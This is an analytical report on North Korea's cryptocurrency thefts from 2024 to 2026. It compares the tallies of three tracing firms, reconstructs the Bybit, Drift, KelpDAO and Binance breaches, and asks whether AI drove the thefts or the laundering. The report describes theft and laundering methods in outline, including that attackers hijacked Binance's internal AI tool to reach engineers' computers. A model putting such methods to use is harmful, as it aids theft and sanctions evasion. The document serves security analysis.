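# Does AI explain North Korea's record cryptocurrency thefts? The accounts of Chainalysis, Elliptic and TRM Labs

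## How much has North Korea stolen, and how do the firms count it?

Hackers working for North Korea (the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, or DPRK) have been stealing cryptocurrency on a large scale since at least 2017. According to Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), US and other officials believe the government spends the proceeds on weapons of mass destruction and ballistic missiles. The figures most often quoted are about $1.3 billion for 2024, $2.0 billion for 2025 and $7.4 billion for 2026 up to 30 October. Most of the 2026 total came from a single company, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, on 29 October.

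Over the same years AI systems became much better at writing software and imitating people, so it is natural to suspect that AI played a part. That could mean that North Korean hackers use AI somewhere in their work, that software carried out a theft without a person approving each step (which need not involve AI), or that AI is the reason the totals grew. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, and the claim about growth depends on what grew. The usual figures come from Chainalysis, Elliptic and TRM Labs, and they differ by more than a casual reader would guess.

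### The ledger and the firms that read it

Cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether exist as entries on a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read. Each entry records an amount moving from one address to another. A wallet holds the private keys, secret codes that authorise payments from its addresses, and whoever has the keys can move the coins. Many people leave their coins with an exchange, a company that trades and stores cryptocurrency for its customers. Exchanges keep part of their holdings in hot wallets, which stay online so that customers can withdraw quickly. Some cryptocurrencies are stablecoins, tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar. The company that issues a stablecoin can usually freeze it, but bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could do so.

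The ledger contains no names, so blockchain-analytics firms work out which addresses belong to which exchange, business or criminal group, and charge for access to the results. Chainalysis sells tracing software to police forces and tax agencies, and transaction monitoring to exchanges and banks. TRM Labs, another American firm, has a similar range, and Elliptic does comparable work from London. Both American firms also sell AI products, which is relevant to their comments on AI. The firms tally stolen coins using the same databases that underlie their products.

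### From a theft to a yearly total

To count a theft, a firm first has to notice it. Large thefts are hard to miss. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) reports that at about 4:20 p.m. New York time on 29 October, funds began leaving Binance's hot wallets on several blockchains at once. Firms can more easily miss thefts from individuals and small projects, since many victims never report them.

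Next the firm converts the coins into dollars. Chainalysis uses the price at the time of the theft, according to its analysis of 2025, which Asia Times republished. The choice of date makes a small difference. EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026) gives TRM's value for the Binance transfers as $6.36 billion when they happened and $6.23 billion when TRM reported them, a gap of 2%. The general level of prices matters more, because the same amount of bitcoin is worth more dollars in a year when its price is high. Part of any rise in the totals may therefore come from higher prices rather than from the hackers' methods.

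The firms must then judge who carried out each theft. Elliptic calls this attribution "not an exact science" (quoted in SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Have Stolen $2 Billion in Cryptocurrency in 2025*, 2025) and combines blockchain analysis, familiar laundering patterns and intelligence sources. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) examines the theft of $292 million from KelpDAO, a decentralised-finance project, in April 2026. It traced some of the money that had paid for the preparations to a bitcoin wallet controlled by Wu Huihui, a Chinese broker indicted in 2023 for laundering earlier North Korean thefts. Other funds came from a theft at BTCTurk, an exchange previously robbed by TraderTraitor, the North Korean group that the FBI holds responsible for the Bybit and Binance thefts. The laundering after the KelpDAO theft also matched the group's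 habits.

That is good evidence of a connection, but the ledger only shows money moving between addresses and cannot by itself establish who controls them. Criminals can share a broker, and a laundering network with several clients may leave similar trails for all of them. A firm's description of North Korean laundering habits will also be partly circular if the firm used those habits to decide which thefts were North Korean.

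The FBI has also blamed North Korea for the two largest thefts, from the exchanges Binance and Bybit. It did so quickly after the Bybit theft in February 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. North Korea denies the accusations. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026), dated the day of the theft, blames TraderTraitor. Chainalysis reached the same conclusion by the next morning, based on blockchain activity in the hours after the theft.

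These attributions sometimes change. Chainalysis originally put North Korea's thefts in 2023 at $1.0 billion across 20 hacks. A year later, *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* cut the sum to $660.5 million. Chainalysis had decided that certain large hacks were probably not North Korean, and had found enough smaller North Korean ones to keep the number at 20. Because of the revision, the reported increase in thefts for 2024 was 103%, when it would have been about a third against the original figure.

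### The yearly figures

| Firm | 2024 | 2025 | Growth, 2024 to 2025 | 2026 to 30 October | Cumulative total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | $1.34bn | $2.02bn | 51% | – | $6.75bn to December 2025 |
| Elliptic | about $0.7bn (implied) | over $2bn in nine months | nearly 200% | – | over $6bn to September 2025 |
| TRM Labs | nearly $0.8bn | about $1.7bn (implied) | somewhat over 100% | $7.4bn | $12.8bn since 2017 |

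Elliptic described its 2025 total as "almost triple last year's tally", so its implied 2024 figure is roughly $0.7 billion. TRM Labs attributed 64% of everything hackers stole in 2025 to North Korea, and OODA Loop gives TRM's total for all hackers that year as $2.7 billion. TRM's implied 2025 figure for North Korea is therefore about $1.7 billion.

So thefts grew by half, doubled or nearly tripled between 2024 and 2025, depending on the firm, and any explanation of the jump has to account for a different increase in each case. The firms nearly agree on the 2025 total, and most of the difference comes from their figures for 2024. Chainalysis considered 2024 the worst year to that point. Elliptic's earlier record was 2022, at $1.35 billion according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bybit Theft Drives Record-Breaking $2bn Haul for North Korea* (2025), and its 2024 total was only about half of that.

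Chainalysis and TRM Labs both estimated that hackers of every kind stole $2.2 billion in 2024, but they disagree about North Korea's share. Chainalysis attributed 61% to North Korea. TRM Labs' *Category deep-dive* (2025) attributed about 35%, counting only attacks that TRM could link to North Korea with moderate or higher confidence. An outsider cannot settle the disagreement by comparing the firms' lists of attacks. The Record's *Over $3.4 billion in crypto stolen throughout 2025* (2025) reports that Andrew Fierman, Chainalysis's head of national security intelligence, declined to say which other incidents lay behind the firm's 2025 figure.

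Counting small thefts greatly changes the number of attacks but has much less effect on the total stolen. Chainalysis counted 47 North Korean incidents in 2024 and reported 74% fewer known attacks in 2025, which would be about a dozen. Elliptic attributed the Bybit theft and at least 33 others to North Korea in the first nine months of 2025. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* lists 79 incidents for the year and warns that mainstream reporting misses hundreds of smaller thefts from individuals, founders and small projects. Yet its total is $2.06 billion, almost the same as Chainalysis' $2.02 billion. The claim that North Korea attacked less often in 2025 is therefore much less certain than the total stolen. It may be true only of large attacks on exchanges, and not of North Korean hacking as a whole.

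The firms also differ in what they count as theft. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) counts only hacks and exploits, leaving out phishing, scams and the earnings of North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. Elliptic's account of 2025 includes attacks on wealthy individuals.

North Korea's share of global losses raises the same difficulty, and it also changes when other criminals steal more or less. TRM calculates the share as 7% in 2020, 39% in 2024 (revised from 35%) and 64% in 2025. For 2026 up to 30 October, TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts it at 85%, while Chainalysis' figure for 2026 is 89%. These shares are not always fractions of the same total, even when they come from one firm. Chainalysis' widely quoted 76% for 2025 covers only thefts from exchanges and other services. North Korea's share was about 59%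 of the $3.4 billion that Chainalysis counted as stolen that year, which includes thefts from personal wallets.

TRM's long-run total is lower than Chainalysis's. TRM counts $12.8 billion stolen since 2017, including $7.4 billion in 2026, which leaves about $5.4 billion to the end of 2025. Chainalysis counts $6.75 billion to that date and describes its figure as a lower bound. About $0.8 billion of the gap comes from 2024 and 2025. TRM also lists only 100 incidents in almost ten years, whereas Chainalysis counted 67 in 2023 and 2024 combined.

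The familiar sequence of $1.3 billion, $2.0 billion and $7.4 billion takes its first two numbers from Chainalysis and its third from TRM, so its year-to-year changes are not measured on one scale. TRM's own figures also show an increase, of about ninefold from 2024 to 2026. The mixed sequence rises between five- and sixfold, so if anything it understates the growth.

### The totals without the largest theft

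In each of the three years one theft outweighed every other. In 2024 it was DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese exchange that lost 4,502.9 bitcoin, worth $305 million at the time. In 2025 it was Bybit, at $1.46 billion or $1.5 billion depending on the firm. In 2026 it was Binance. Taking the largest theft out of each year of the mixed sequence gives:

- 2024 (Chainalysis): $1.34 billion less $0.31 billion leaves $1.0 billion.
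- 2025 (Chainalysis): $2.02 billion less $1.5 billion leaves $0.5 billion.
- 2026 to 30 October (TRM Labs): $7.4 billion less $6.36 billion leaves $1.0 billion.

By this count, the rest of North Korea's thefts halved and then recovered, and the records of 2025 and 2026 each depend on one night's theft. TRM Labs attributed $643 million to North Korea in the first half of 2026, down from roughly $1.7 billion in the first half of 2025. On the morning of 29 October, its tally for 2026 would have been about $1.0 billion, well below the previous year's, and anyone writing about the trend that day would have been explaining a decline. The Binance theft then made 2026 a record year, and most of the money moved in about 20 minutes.

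The result is less clear with TRM's figures throughout. The remainder is then about $0.5 billion in 2024, $0.3 billion in 2025 and $1.0 billion in 2026, so the total from smaller thefts roughly doubled in two years. But KelpDAO and Drift, another decentralised-finance project, account for $577 million of the $1.0 billion. Since 2017, five thefts (Binance, Bybit, Ronin, Bitget and DMM Bitcoin) make up $9.1 billion of TRM Labs' $12.8 billion.

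Because a few large hacks make up most of the total, a single wrong attribution could also change it substantially. If the firms and the FBI were wrong about Binance alone, 2026 would be a fairly ordinary year instead of the worst on record. There is no particular reason to think they are wrong, and their agreement is some evidence that they are right. But attributions can change, and Chainalysis revised its 2023 figure by reassigning a few large hacks.

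Leaving the Binance theft out of the total cannot rule out a role for AI, because if AI helped the attackers get in, its effect is left out too. The size of the jump doesn't show that AI played a role either. Hacks vary enormously in size, and by Chainalysis' measure the largest in 2025 was more than 1,000 times the size of the typical one. A yearly total can therefore triple because one attempt succeeded against an unusually rich target, with no change in the attackers' tools or skill. Three yearly totals are too few to distinguish better methods from luck, so doing that requires evidence about how the attackers got into a handful of companies.

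## How did the attackers get into Bybit, Binance and other large targets?

Moving cryptocurrency out of a wallet requires a valid signature, a code that the wallet's private key generates for one particular transaction. Large holders usually rely on signing infrastructure (the people, devices and software that together authorise transfers) rather than on one person with one key. A thief can try to steal the key or to get the signing infrastructure to approve a transfer that its owners never intended. In the biggest recent thefts, the attackers mostly did the latter.

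| Target | Date | Sum | First point of access | Control that failed | AI in the published account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit | February 2025 | $1.46bn | Developer's laptop at a wallet supplier | Signers trusted a falsified display | None |
| Drift | 1 April 2026 | $285m | Staff, deceived in person over months | Signers approved transactions in advance, with no delay before they took effect | Speculation by TRM's analysts |
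| KelpDAO | 18 April 2026 | $292m | Two data servers | A single verifier checked transfers | No specific role |
| Bitget | 24 September 2026 | $387m | – | – | – |
| Binance | 29 October 2026 | $6.36bn | Engineers' computers, through a search advert and a fake job interview | Stolen credentials gave access to hot-wallet signing | Attackers used Binance's own internal AI tool |

### Bybit

Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, lost the money from a cold wallet, whose keys are kept offline. This makes the keys hard to steal, but it doesn't protect owners who approve the wrong transfer. TRM Labs traces the theft to a compromised signing interface from Safe{Wallet}, software that Bybit used to prepare and approve transactions. Safe, which supplies the software, said that attackers had broken into the laptop of one of its developers. Bybit's signers then approved a different transfer from the one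 shown on their screens.

The attackers reached Bybit through a supply-chain compromise, first breaking into a company whose software Bybit relied on. The attack was also social engineering, at least in a broad sense, because the last step worked only if people at Bybit believed what the software showed them. Requiring several signatures is meant to catch bad transactions, but it is much less effective when every signer sees the same falsified display.

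The overlap affects any count of causes, because one analyst can correctly list Bybit as a human failure and another as a supplier's failure. The Bybit theft made up most of North Korea's record total for 2025. Neither description of it involves AI, and nothing in the method required AI.

### Drift and KelpDAO

The Drift theft required far more deception. Drift is a derivatives exchange that runs as software on the Solana blockchain, and a Security Council of key-holders can approve changes to it. According to TRM Labs, people working for North Korea met Drift employees in person over several months, possibly a first for a North Korean cryptocurrency theft. TRM believes a group other than TraderTraitor was responsible.

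The attackers' preparations first became visible on the blockchain on 11 March, when they withdrew a small amount of ether from Tornado Cash, a mixer. Between 23 and 30 March they persuaded members of the Security Council to sign transactions in advance. A Solana transaction normally expires after about 90 seconds, but a feature called a durable nonce keeps it valid indefinitely, so someone can sign it on an offline device and send it later. The transactions looked routine, and the signers did not know how the attackers would use them.

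On 27 March Drift also changed its approval rules so that two signatures out of five were enough, with no timelock. A timelock is a compulsory wait between approving a change and carrying it out, and it might have given somebody time to notice.

Meanwhile, the attackers had created a token and traded it back and forth to give it an apparent price, and Drift's price feeds accepted it as genuine collateral. On 1 April they sent the pre-signed transactions and took $285 million in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes. They could move this quickly because they had spent weeks preparing. Software could easily have sent the withdrawals, but that would have required only a script with a fixed list of steps, not AI.

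TRM's analysts have begun to speculate that AI helped with reconnaissance and social engineering in attacks like the Drift theft. It could have, since a language model can research employees and draft messages. But the most unusual thing about the Drift theft is that people turned up to meetings, and AI would have helped least with that.

The KelpDAO theft involved a different kind of failure. KelpDAO issued a token called rsETH, which users could move between blockchains over a bridge. When someone destroyed rsETH on one chain, the bridge released the same amount on Ethereum. Before the release, a service called a verifier had to check the first chain's records to confirm that the tokens were gone.

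According to TRM Labs, the attackers took over two of the servers that supplied the verifier with blockchain data and replaced their software so that it reported false records. They then flooded the other servers with traffic until the verifier switched to the two compromised ones. The verifier wrongly confirmed that tokens had been destroyed, and the bridge released about 116,500 rsETH, worth $292 million.

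LayerZero, which designed the bridge, allowed users to require agreement among several independent verifiers. KelpDAO used only one, run by LayerZero itself. If KelpDAO had also required a second verifier that used other data, the false message would probably have failed.

KelpDAO fits poorly with the idea that people are the weak point, because no employee had to approve anything during the theft itself. It isn't a clear counterexample, though, because TRM does not explain how the attackers got into the two servers, and they may have started by deceiving an administrator. If choosing a single verifier also counts as a human mistake, then so does every security failure, and blaming people no longer distinguishes one failure from another.

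### Bitget and Binance

*FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that Bitget, another exchange, blamed North Korean hackers for the theft of more than $387 million. Naming a culprit doesn't show how the attackers got in, so the Bitget theft adds to the total stolen without supporting any particular explanation for it.

Much more is public about Binance. The exchange first blamed one engineer's compromised laptop, then added that there had been other "points of breach". On 3 November it published an account of a campaign that lasted almost five months. Muncaster (2026) describes the steps in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*. They involved three employees, whom Binance calls Engineers A, B and C.

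In June, Engineer A, who worked on the systems behind Binance's wallets, clicked on a malicious search advert and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Apple computers. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*, adds that the engineer was trying to install a popular AI coding tool. Binance's security team noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials. By then the attackers had learned Engineer A's role and who the engineer's teammates were.

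In September, someone posing as a project director approached Engineer B through a genuine job-hunting platform. A supposed human-resources officer held the first interview and shared a social media account full of personal photographs and videos to build trust. At a second interview, over a chat app, the engineer agreed to download an "assignment" onto a work computer. The assignment installed malware that the computer's security software missed. Binance described the malware as "zero-day", meaning that defenders had not seen it before. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) also mentions a virtual meeting with the fictitious company's chief executive.

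On 20 October the attackers used Engineer B's computer to reach one of Binance's internal AI tools, and used that tool to take control of the computers of Engineers A and C. On Engineer A's computer they found a token, a stored credential that let its holder install software on the company's systems. Nine days later they logged on to Engineer C's computer, used Engineer A's credentials to install their own package, and ran a malicious script.

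The first transfers followed within minutes. Between 20:05 and 20:09 GMT, five hot wallets sent 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, to an address the attackers controlled. Chainalysis found that on Ethereum the attackers submitted valid signed authorisations that let a Binance wallet run their code, then made the wallet send out all its funds. Wallets on other blockchains appeared to send ordinary signed transfers. The blockchains worked normally and carried out instructions that had Binance's own signatures, which is why TRM Labs points to Binance's hot-wallet signing infrastructure.

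Stopping the theft was slow for the same reason. Suspending withdrawals did not stop every unauthorised transfer, and Binance's staff had to devise new procedures to revoke the permissions the attackers had given themselves. The Straits Times reports that the last unauthorised transfer left at 23:56 GMT, nearly four hours after the first.

### How long the Binance attack took

Sabin (2026), in *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist*, reports Chainalysis's finding that the hackers took the billions in as little as 20 minutes. That can be true of most of the money, but smaller transfers went on all evening, so the short times in early coverage can make the attack look faster than it was.

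Sabin also reports TRM's finding that preparations began only 36 hours beforehand. TRM was watching the blockchain, where the first visible step might be the funding of a wallet, while Binance found an earlier step, in June, by examining its own computers. The attackers did spend months on the work, though a reader who saw only TRM's figure might suspect that AI had compressed it into a day and a half.

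Software certainly carried out part of the theft. Binance described a script, and Eric Jardine, Chainalysis's head of research, told Sabin that the transactions were too fast and too numerous for a person to have approved each one. That is good evidence of automation, but not of an AI agent choosing the steps, because a script can send thousands of transactions by following fixed rules. People had already spent months obtaining the access the script needed.

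### Where AI appears in Binance's account

Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, alongside fake interviews and malicious downloads. This is the most direct mention of AI in any of these accounts. The attackers used Binance's AI tool to get from one employee's computer to two others, but the account does not show that they used any AI of their own.

How much the AI itself mattered depends on what the tool could do. If it was an agent with permission to run commands on engineers' machines, the attackers may have used it to do work that would otherwise have needed more skill or time. If it only had wide access, a conventional administration tool with the same permissions might have worked just as well. Binance later rebuilt both the tool and its access controls, according to Muncaster, which suggests that excessive permissions were at least part of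 the problem. Either way, companies that give AI tools broad access to their systems create another way for intruders to reach those systems.

The AI coding tool in June played a smaller part, serving as bait because Engineer A wanted to install it. Attackers have an obvious reason to advertise where programmers are looking, and in 2026 many were looking for AI tools.

The reported details don't show whether the attackers used AI in the fake interviews, where one might expect it to have been used for inventing faces and voices or producing fluent English. Richard Teng, Binance's chief executive, said that the attackers used a "self-destruct mechanism" that erased their tools and traces as they went, so some of the evidence is probably permanently lost. Finding no signs of AI on Binance's computers would therefore be weaker evidence than usual that the attackers didn't use it. Even without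 the erasure, it would show little about messages and profiles that the attackers prepared on their own machines.

The official statements do not establish how the attackers got in. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that the FBI used its alert of 31 October to ask companies to block a list of addresses. The alert supports the attribution to North Korea, but the account of the break-in still comes mainly from the victim.

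Binance has some interest in describing its attackers as sophisticated. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra was less flattering. He told Muncaster that firms should expect employees to attend interviews on company time and should control what they can download and run. Later in November, Binance hired three security companies, Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains, to review its procedures, according to Bulusu (2026), in *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*. Their findings could change the account of the breach, as Binance's own investigation already did once.

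### Do the firms' explanations fit?

Elliptic argued in its account of 2025 that people were increasingly the weak point in cryptocurrency security. Drift and the Binance interviews fit this well. Bybit fits if we count deceiving the signers through their screens, and KelpDAO mostly doesn't.

Michael Barnhart of the security company DTEX told The Straits Times that experts and officials have warned about fake job interviews for years. A method already in use can explain how the hackers got in, but it can explain why the totals rose only if it became more common or more successful. Binance reported that it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts during 2026, which shows that the attackers are persistent. Without comparable counts for earlier years, that figure cannot show an increase. It also cannot show whether AI made the attempts cheaper.

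TRM Labs says attackers have shifted from exploiting bugs in code to targeting keys, signers and third parties, particularly at large exchanges. This account fits more of the cases. Bybit's attackers reached its signers through a supplier, Drift's went to the signers directly, and Binance's took control of signing. KelpDAO fits in part because it depended on an outside company's verifier, although neither KelpDAO nor Drift is a typical large exchange.

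But the change may be less new for North Korea than for hackers in general. TRM Labs' April report describes "simple private key compromises" as the country's traditional method and contrasts them with the elaborate manipulation at Drift. By that account, North Korean hackers already targeted keys and have since learned to obtain valid approvals without stealing the keys.

Chainalysis puts more weight on attacks becoming fewer and larger. Greig cites the firm's figures for the average reported loss per attack, which rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026. A single very large theft can greatly raise this average. If the 2026 average covers all of the roughly $7.4 billion that TRM counts for that year, there were about 40 attacks. Without Binance, the other 39 would average about $27 million, well below the 2021 figure. Forty attacks would also be several times the dozen or so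 that Chainalysis counted in 2025, which would contradict the claim that attacks are becoming fewer. The two firms count differently and this check is rough, but it gives little support to the idea that the typical North Korean theft has grown.

Chainalysis also stresses false recruiters and planted IT workers. The use of false recruiters closely matches the Binance case. Planted workers are hired under false identities, so the employer gives them access. They are a real and apparently growing problem. Vijay Balasubramaniyan, who runs the security company Pindrop, told Sabin that North Koreans made up one in 343 job applications across its customers in 2025 and one in 47 in 2026, about a sevenfold increase. He attributed much of the increase to cheap AI tools.

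Part of that rise could come from better detection or a change in Pindrop's customers. More importantly, the published accounts of Bybit, Drift, KelpDAO and Binance don't involve a planted worker, and the compromised engineers at Binance were victims of the attack. AI may well have helped thousands of false applicants without having much effect on the thefts that dominate the totals.

None of these explanations accounts very well for the size of the Binance theft. The attackers spent months deceiving people at Drift in person and stole $285 million. They also spent months on Binance and stole about 22 times as much, but that operation was probably not 22 times as sophisticated. The more obvious difference is that one set of credentials at the world's largest exchange gave them a way to reach billions of dollars in online wallets that were ready to pay out.

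Brian Peretti, a former chief technology officer at the US Treasury, said in Claims Journal's *North Koreans Seen as Likely Hackers in Massive Binance Heist* (2026) that he did not know how anyone could move $6 billion out of a bank. Regulations require checks at both the sending and receiving institutions, and staff can stop a suspicious payment on the way.

Better tools could still have mattered at Binance, because richer targets are usually harder to break into. Binance's security team caught the first intrusion in June and, by its own count, dozens of other attempts that year. If AI made the difference, it probably did so by helping the attackers get past those defences in September and October. The attackers destroyed much of the evidence from those months.

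## How is the stolen money laundered, and does AI direct it?

Before North Korea can spend stolen coins, launderers have to hide where the coins came from and find someone who will pay ordinary money for them. Anyone can follow the coins on the ledger, and exchanges and token issuers try to block them. Much of the hiding involves making many small transfers, which software can do easily, so people have asked whether AI now runs this part of the laundering.

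### From stolen tokens to cash

Launderers usually begin by swapping tokens that an issuer can freeze, such as stablecoins, for ether or bitcoin. They often do this on decentralised exchanges, which are blockchain programs that let people trade tokens without identification. Then they use bridges to move the value between blockchains. To trace each transfer, an investigator has to match a deposit on one blockchain with a withdrawal on another. Global Ledger (2026), a report by another tracing company, found that hackers of every kind sent $2.01 billion through bridges in 2025, more than three times what they sent through mixers.

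Mixing comes next, or between other steps. In a coinjoin, many users combine their bitcoin in one transaction and take out equal amounts, so an observer can see whose coins went in but can't easily tell whose came out. Because the coins are hidden only among those of the other users, a launderer with hundreds of millions of dollars needs a lot of other people's coins. Finally, an over-the-counter broker buys the coins privately and pays in cash or by bank transfer.

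In its analysis of 2025, Chainalysis found that North Korea's launderers typically took about 45 days to launder the coins from a large theft, in three waves. During the first five days or so, they moved the coins through decentralised exchanges and mixers. In the following days, they began using exchanges with weak identity checks, along with more bridges and mixers. From about the twentieth day, they moved towards services that could convert the coins into ordinary money. This last step is the hardest to observe because blockchains don't record a broker's cash payments.

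Chainalysis also found that North Korea relied on Chinese-language laundering services much more than other thieves did. TRM Labs gives underground Chinese brokers a similar role. One is Wu Huihui, whose wallet TRM connected to the KelpDAO theft. Not all the brokers are Chinese or wholly underground. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) found that a Russian who laundered cryptocurrency for North Korea's weapons programme had an account at HTX, a large exchange.

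Software is of limited use for this last step. Brokers provide bank accounts, cash and a willingness to deal with a sanctioned government, which even improved software can't supply.

### What happened to the Binance money

The Binance attackers had to move quickly because billions of dollars of what they stole were in stablecoins that could be frozen. According to Chainalysis, they moved $500 million of the stablecoins into a wallet set aside for swapping, and in nearly 20 minutes exchanged $325 million for $285 million in ether. Ten minutes later they sent the other $175 million to intermediate wallets. The first freezes came by 5:14 p.m. New York time, less than an hour after money began leaving Binance.

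The attackers lost $40 million, or 12%, on the swap, presumably because buying so much ether at once drove up the price they paid. Accepting that loss was reasonable because the coins they sold would soon have been worthless to them. The loss also suggests that the market limited how much they could save, since faster software would not have created more sellers of ether. Cleverer planning might have reduced the loss by spreading the trades more widely.

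Elliptic published its first full count on 2 November. Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) reports that Elliptic counted about 12,000 wallets and more than 40,000 transactions, made on 11 blockchains in under four days. Most of the activity was on Tron, a blockchain popular for stablecoin payments, where the launderers spread the money over roughly 7,700 addresses. Elliptic thought they had turned only an insignificant part of it into cash.

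By then issuers and others had frozen or seized $2.85 billion, about 44% of the stolen money. Earlier counts ranged from the $2.4 billion cited by White (2026), in *It’s always North Korea*, to the $3 billion or more that Binance announced on the night of the theft. After the Bybit theft, the frozen share was only about 3%. Bybit lost mainly ether and tokens tied to it, which are hard to freeze, whereas Binance's hot wallets held a lot of stablecoins, so the higher share doesn't necessarily mean that investigators became much better or that the thieves became careless.

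Freezing money keeps it from the thieves but does not by itself return it to the victim. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) notes that Binance has not confirmed how much it has recovered. The exchange said it had restored backing for about 90% of what users lost, but it used its own reserves, as Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* explains.

The later figures, nearly all from Elliptic, show the remaining money starting to move:

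| Reported for | Frozen or seized | Still in wallets linked to the theft | Sent through coinjoins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November | $2.85bn | $3.24bn | $2.2m |
| 20 November | $2.85bn | $2.35bn | $149m |
| 23 November | – | – | $247m |
| 27 November | $2.85bn | – | $342m |

The $149 million and $247 million in the coinjoin column are more likely to be successive running totals than separate sums. Reiner (2026), in *Binance hack*, treats them as separate, which would make $396 million, but Elliptic's later total was only $342 million. CoinLab's *Binance hackers mix 2,310 BTC ($149M) through coinjoins* (2026) also describes the $149 million as everything mixed since 1 November, about 90% of it in the last four days.

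Price changes may also have affected the third column. Elliptic's figures imply a bitcoin price of almost $79,000 on 2 November and about $64,500 on 20 November. If the firm valued the remaining coins at current prices, part of the $890 million drop in the linked wallets came from bitcoin's falling price rather than laundering.

For more than two weeks the launderers did little with the largest sums. *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by 7 November they had turned $175 million of other assets into about 2,300 bitcoin but had not touched their main ether holdings. On 17 November they emptied five of the nine largest Ethereum addresses connected with the theft and moved 488,000 ether, worth $860 million, into new ones. Reiner reports that they were steadily swapping coins into bitcoin through THORChain, a bridge, and sending the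 bitcoin into coinjoins, often within hours. TraderTraitor had used the same route after the Bybit theft.

AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026) puts the amount that passed through THORChain at more than $600 million, though Elliptic warned that some of it may have gone through twice. The FBI had publicly asked THORChain's operators to block the attackers' addresses. The service says on its website that it doesn't censor transactions or check customers' identities, and its co-founder Chad Barraford argued that criminals would go elsewhere if it closed. TRM estimated that THORChain had earned up to $1 million in fees, so this stage cost less than 0.2% of the amount moved. Kruw, the pseudonymous operator who coordinated most of the coinjoins, also refuses to block such funds, according to Elliptic co-founder Tom Robinson.

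The Binance money is moving more slowly than Chainalysis's 45-day cycle would suggest. Launderers normally use mixers heavily in the first five days, but most of the mixing up to 20 November happened about three weeks after the theft. The 45 days end on 13 December, but Ari Redbord, TRM's head of policy, expects the laundering to take months or even years. Chainalysis derived its cycle from smaller thefts, and launderers may not be able to handle billions of dollars that quickly. Slow computing probably did not cause the delay, since the same people had made tens of thousands of transfers in the first four days.

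### Scripts or an AI agent?

Those first four days prompted two statements that could easily seem to disagree. In one, Chainalysis's Eric Jardine told Sabin, referring to the pace of the transactions, "It had to have been done by a computer." According to van Rooyen (2026), in *Binance hackers using automated laundering 'never seen before'*, Chainalysis considered automation on this scale new. Sabin also asked in the article how AI might strengthen North Korea's operations, so readers might well have taken Jardine's remark as evidence of AI.

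The other came from Robinson, who addressed AI directly. In Elliptic's report of 2 November, which Radar Digital quotes, he called the laundering "clearly automated" but wrote that "nothing we have seen demonstrates an AI agent making decisions". Elliptic had found transfers at regular intervals, in preset amounts, and repeated attempts at operations that had already failed, all of which fits conventional programs.

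Both men can be right, since they agreed that software was making the transfers. Robinson added that nothing in the transfers showed the software choosing what to do as it went along.

Speed is poor evidence for an AI agent. The launderers made about 32,000 transactions on Tron, at up to 1,300 an hour, or roughly one every three seconds. That is too fast for a person to consider each transfer, but slow for an ordinary script. An agent that reasoned about every transfer would be slower than the script.

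A better test would be whether the laundering adapts to changing conditions. TRM Labs' *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime* describes how an agent could split funds as conditions changed, choose bridges by how much money was available to trade, and adjust the size of transfers to get better prices. Elliptic saw almost the opposite. The repeated failures are its most telling evidence, because an agent that examined its errors would probably have tried something else. The regular timing and fixed amounts are less informative, since an agent could start a simple script and leave it to run.

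Even a positive result on this test would not prove that AI directs the laundering. Ordinary trading software already compares prices across exchanges and splits large orders, so launderers could behave adaptively without AI. TRM blurs the difference between AI and ordinary software when it says that work that once needed people can now run as "preprogrammed logic", a phrase that could equally describe a script.

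Transaction patterns also cannot show who wrote the software, because a blockchain records the transfers a program makes, not the program itself. A script written by hand and an equivalent one written by a language model would leave the same entries. It is quite plausible that AI helped write the code, because the launderers worked on 11 blockchains, several of which need different code, and current models write code well. Investigators would need the scripts, the attackers' computers or an AI company's records of the attackers' accounts to confirm this. Robinson's finding is therefore evidence against an AI agent directing individual transfers, at least in the activity Elliptic examined, but it reveals little about whether the launderers used AI to write software.

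If the launderers used AI to write their scripts, it may have saved them days or weeks of work. But they had months to prepare, and they already knew the route through THORChain and the mixers from the Bybit theft.

### Does easier laundering explain the larger thefts?

Laundering affects how much of the stolen money North Korea keeps, but the yearly totals count what the hackers took. The $7.4 billion for 2026 therefore includes money that issuers froze. Excluding the frozen money, the Binance theft would still come to about $3.5 billion, more than twice the Bybit theft, so the record would stand at a lower amount.

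The order of events also makes it unlikely that laundering capacity explains the size of the Binance theft. The attackers took most of the money in about 20 minutes, when there was no evident way to turn such a sum into cash. Three weeks later, $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the theft. Once the attackers were in the hot wallets, they had little reason to leave anything behind, because they lost almost nothing by taking coins they might never sell.

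Laundering capacity could have mattered earlier, by making theft worth the effort. A government that could never sell stolen coins would presumably stop assigning skilled people to steal them. If the laundering of the Bybit money went well, it may have encouraged North Korea to try for larger targets. Causation could also run the other way, with larger thefts attracting more brokers. None of the three firms has published the measure of laundering capacity over time needed to test whether capacity encouraged theft.

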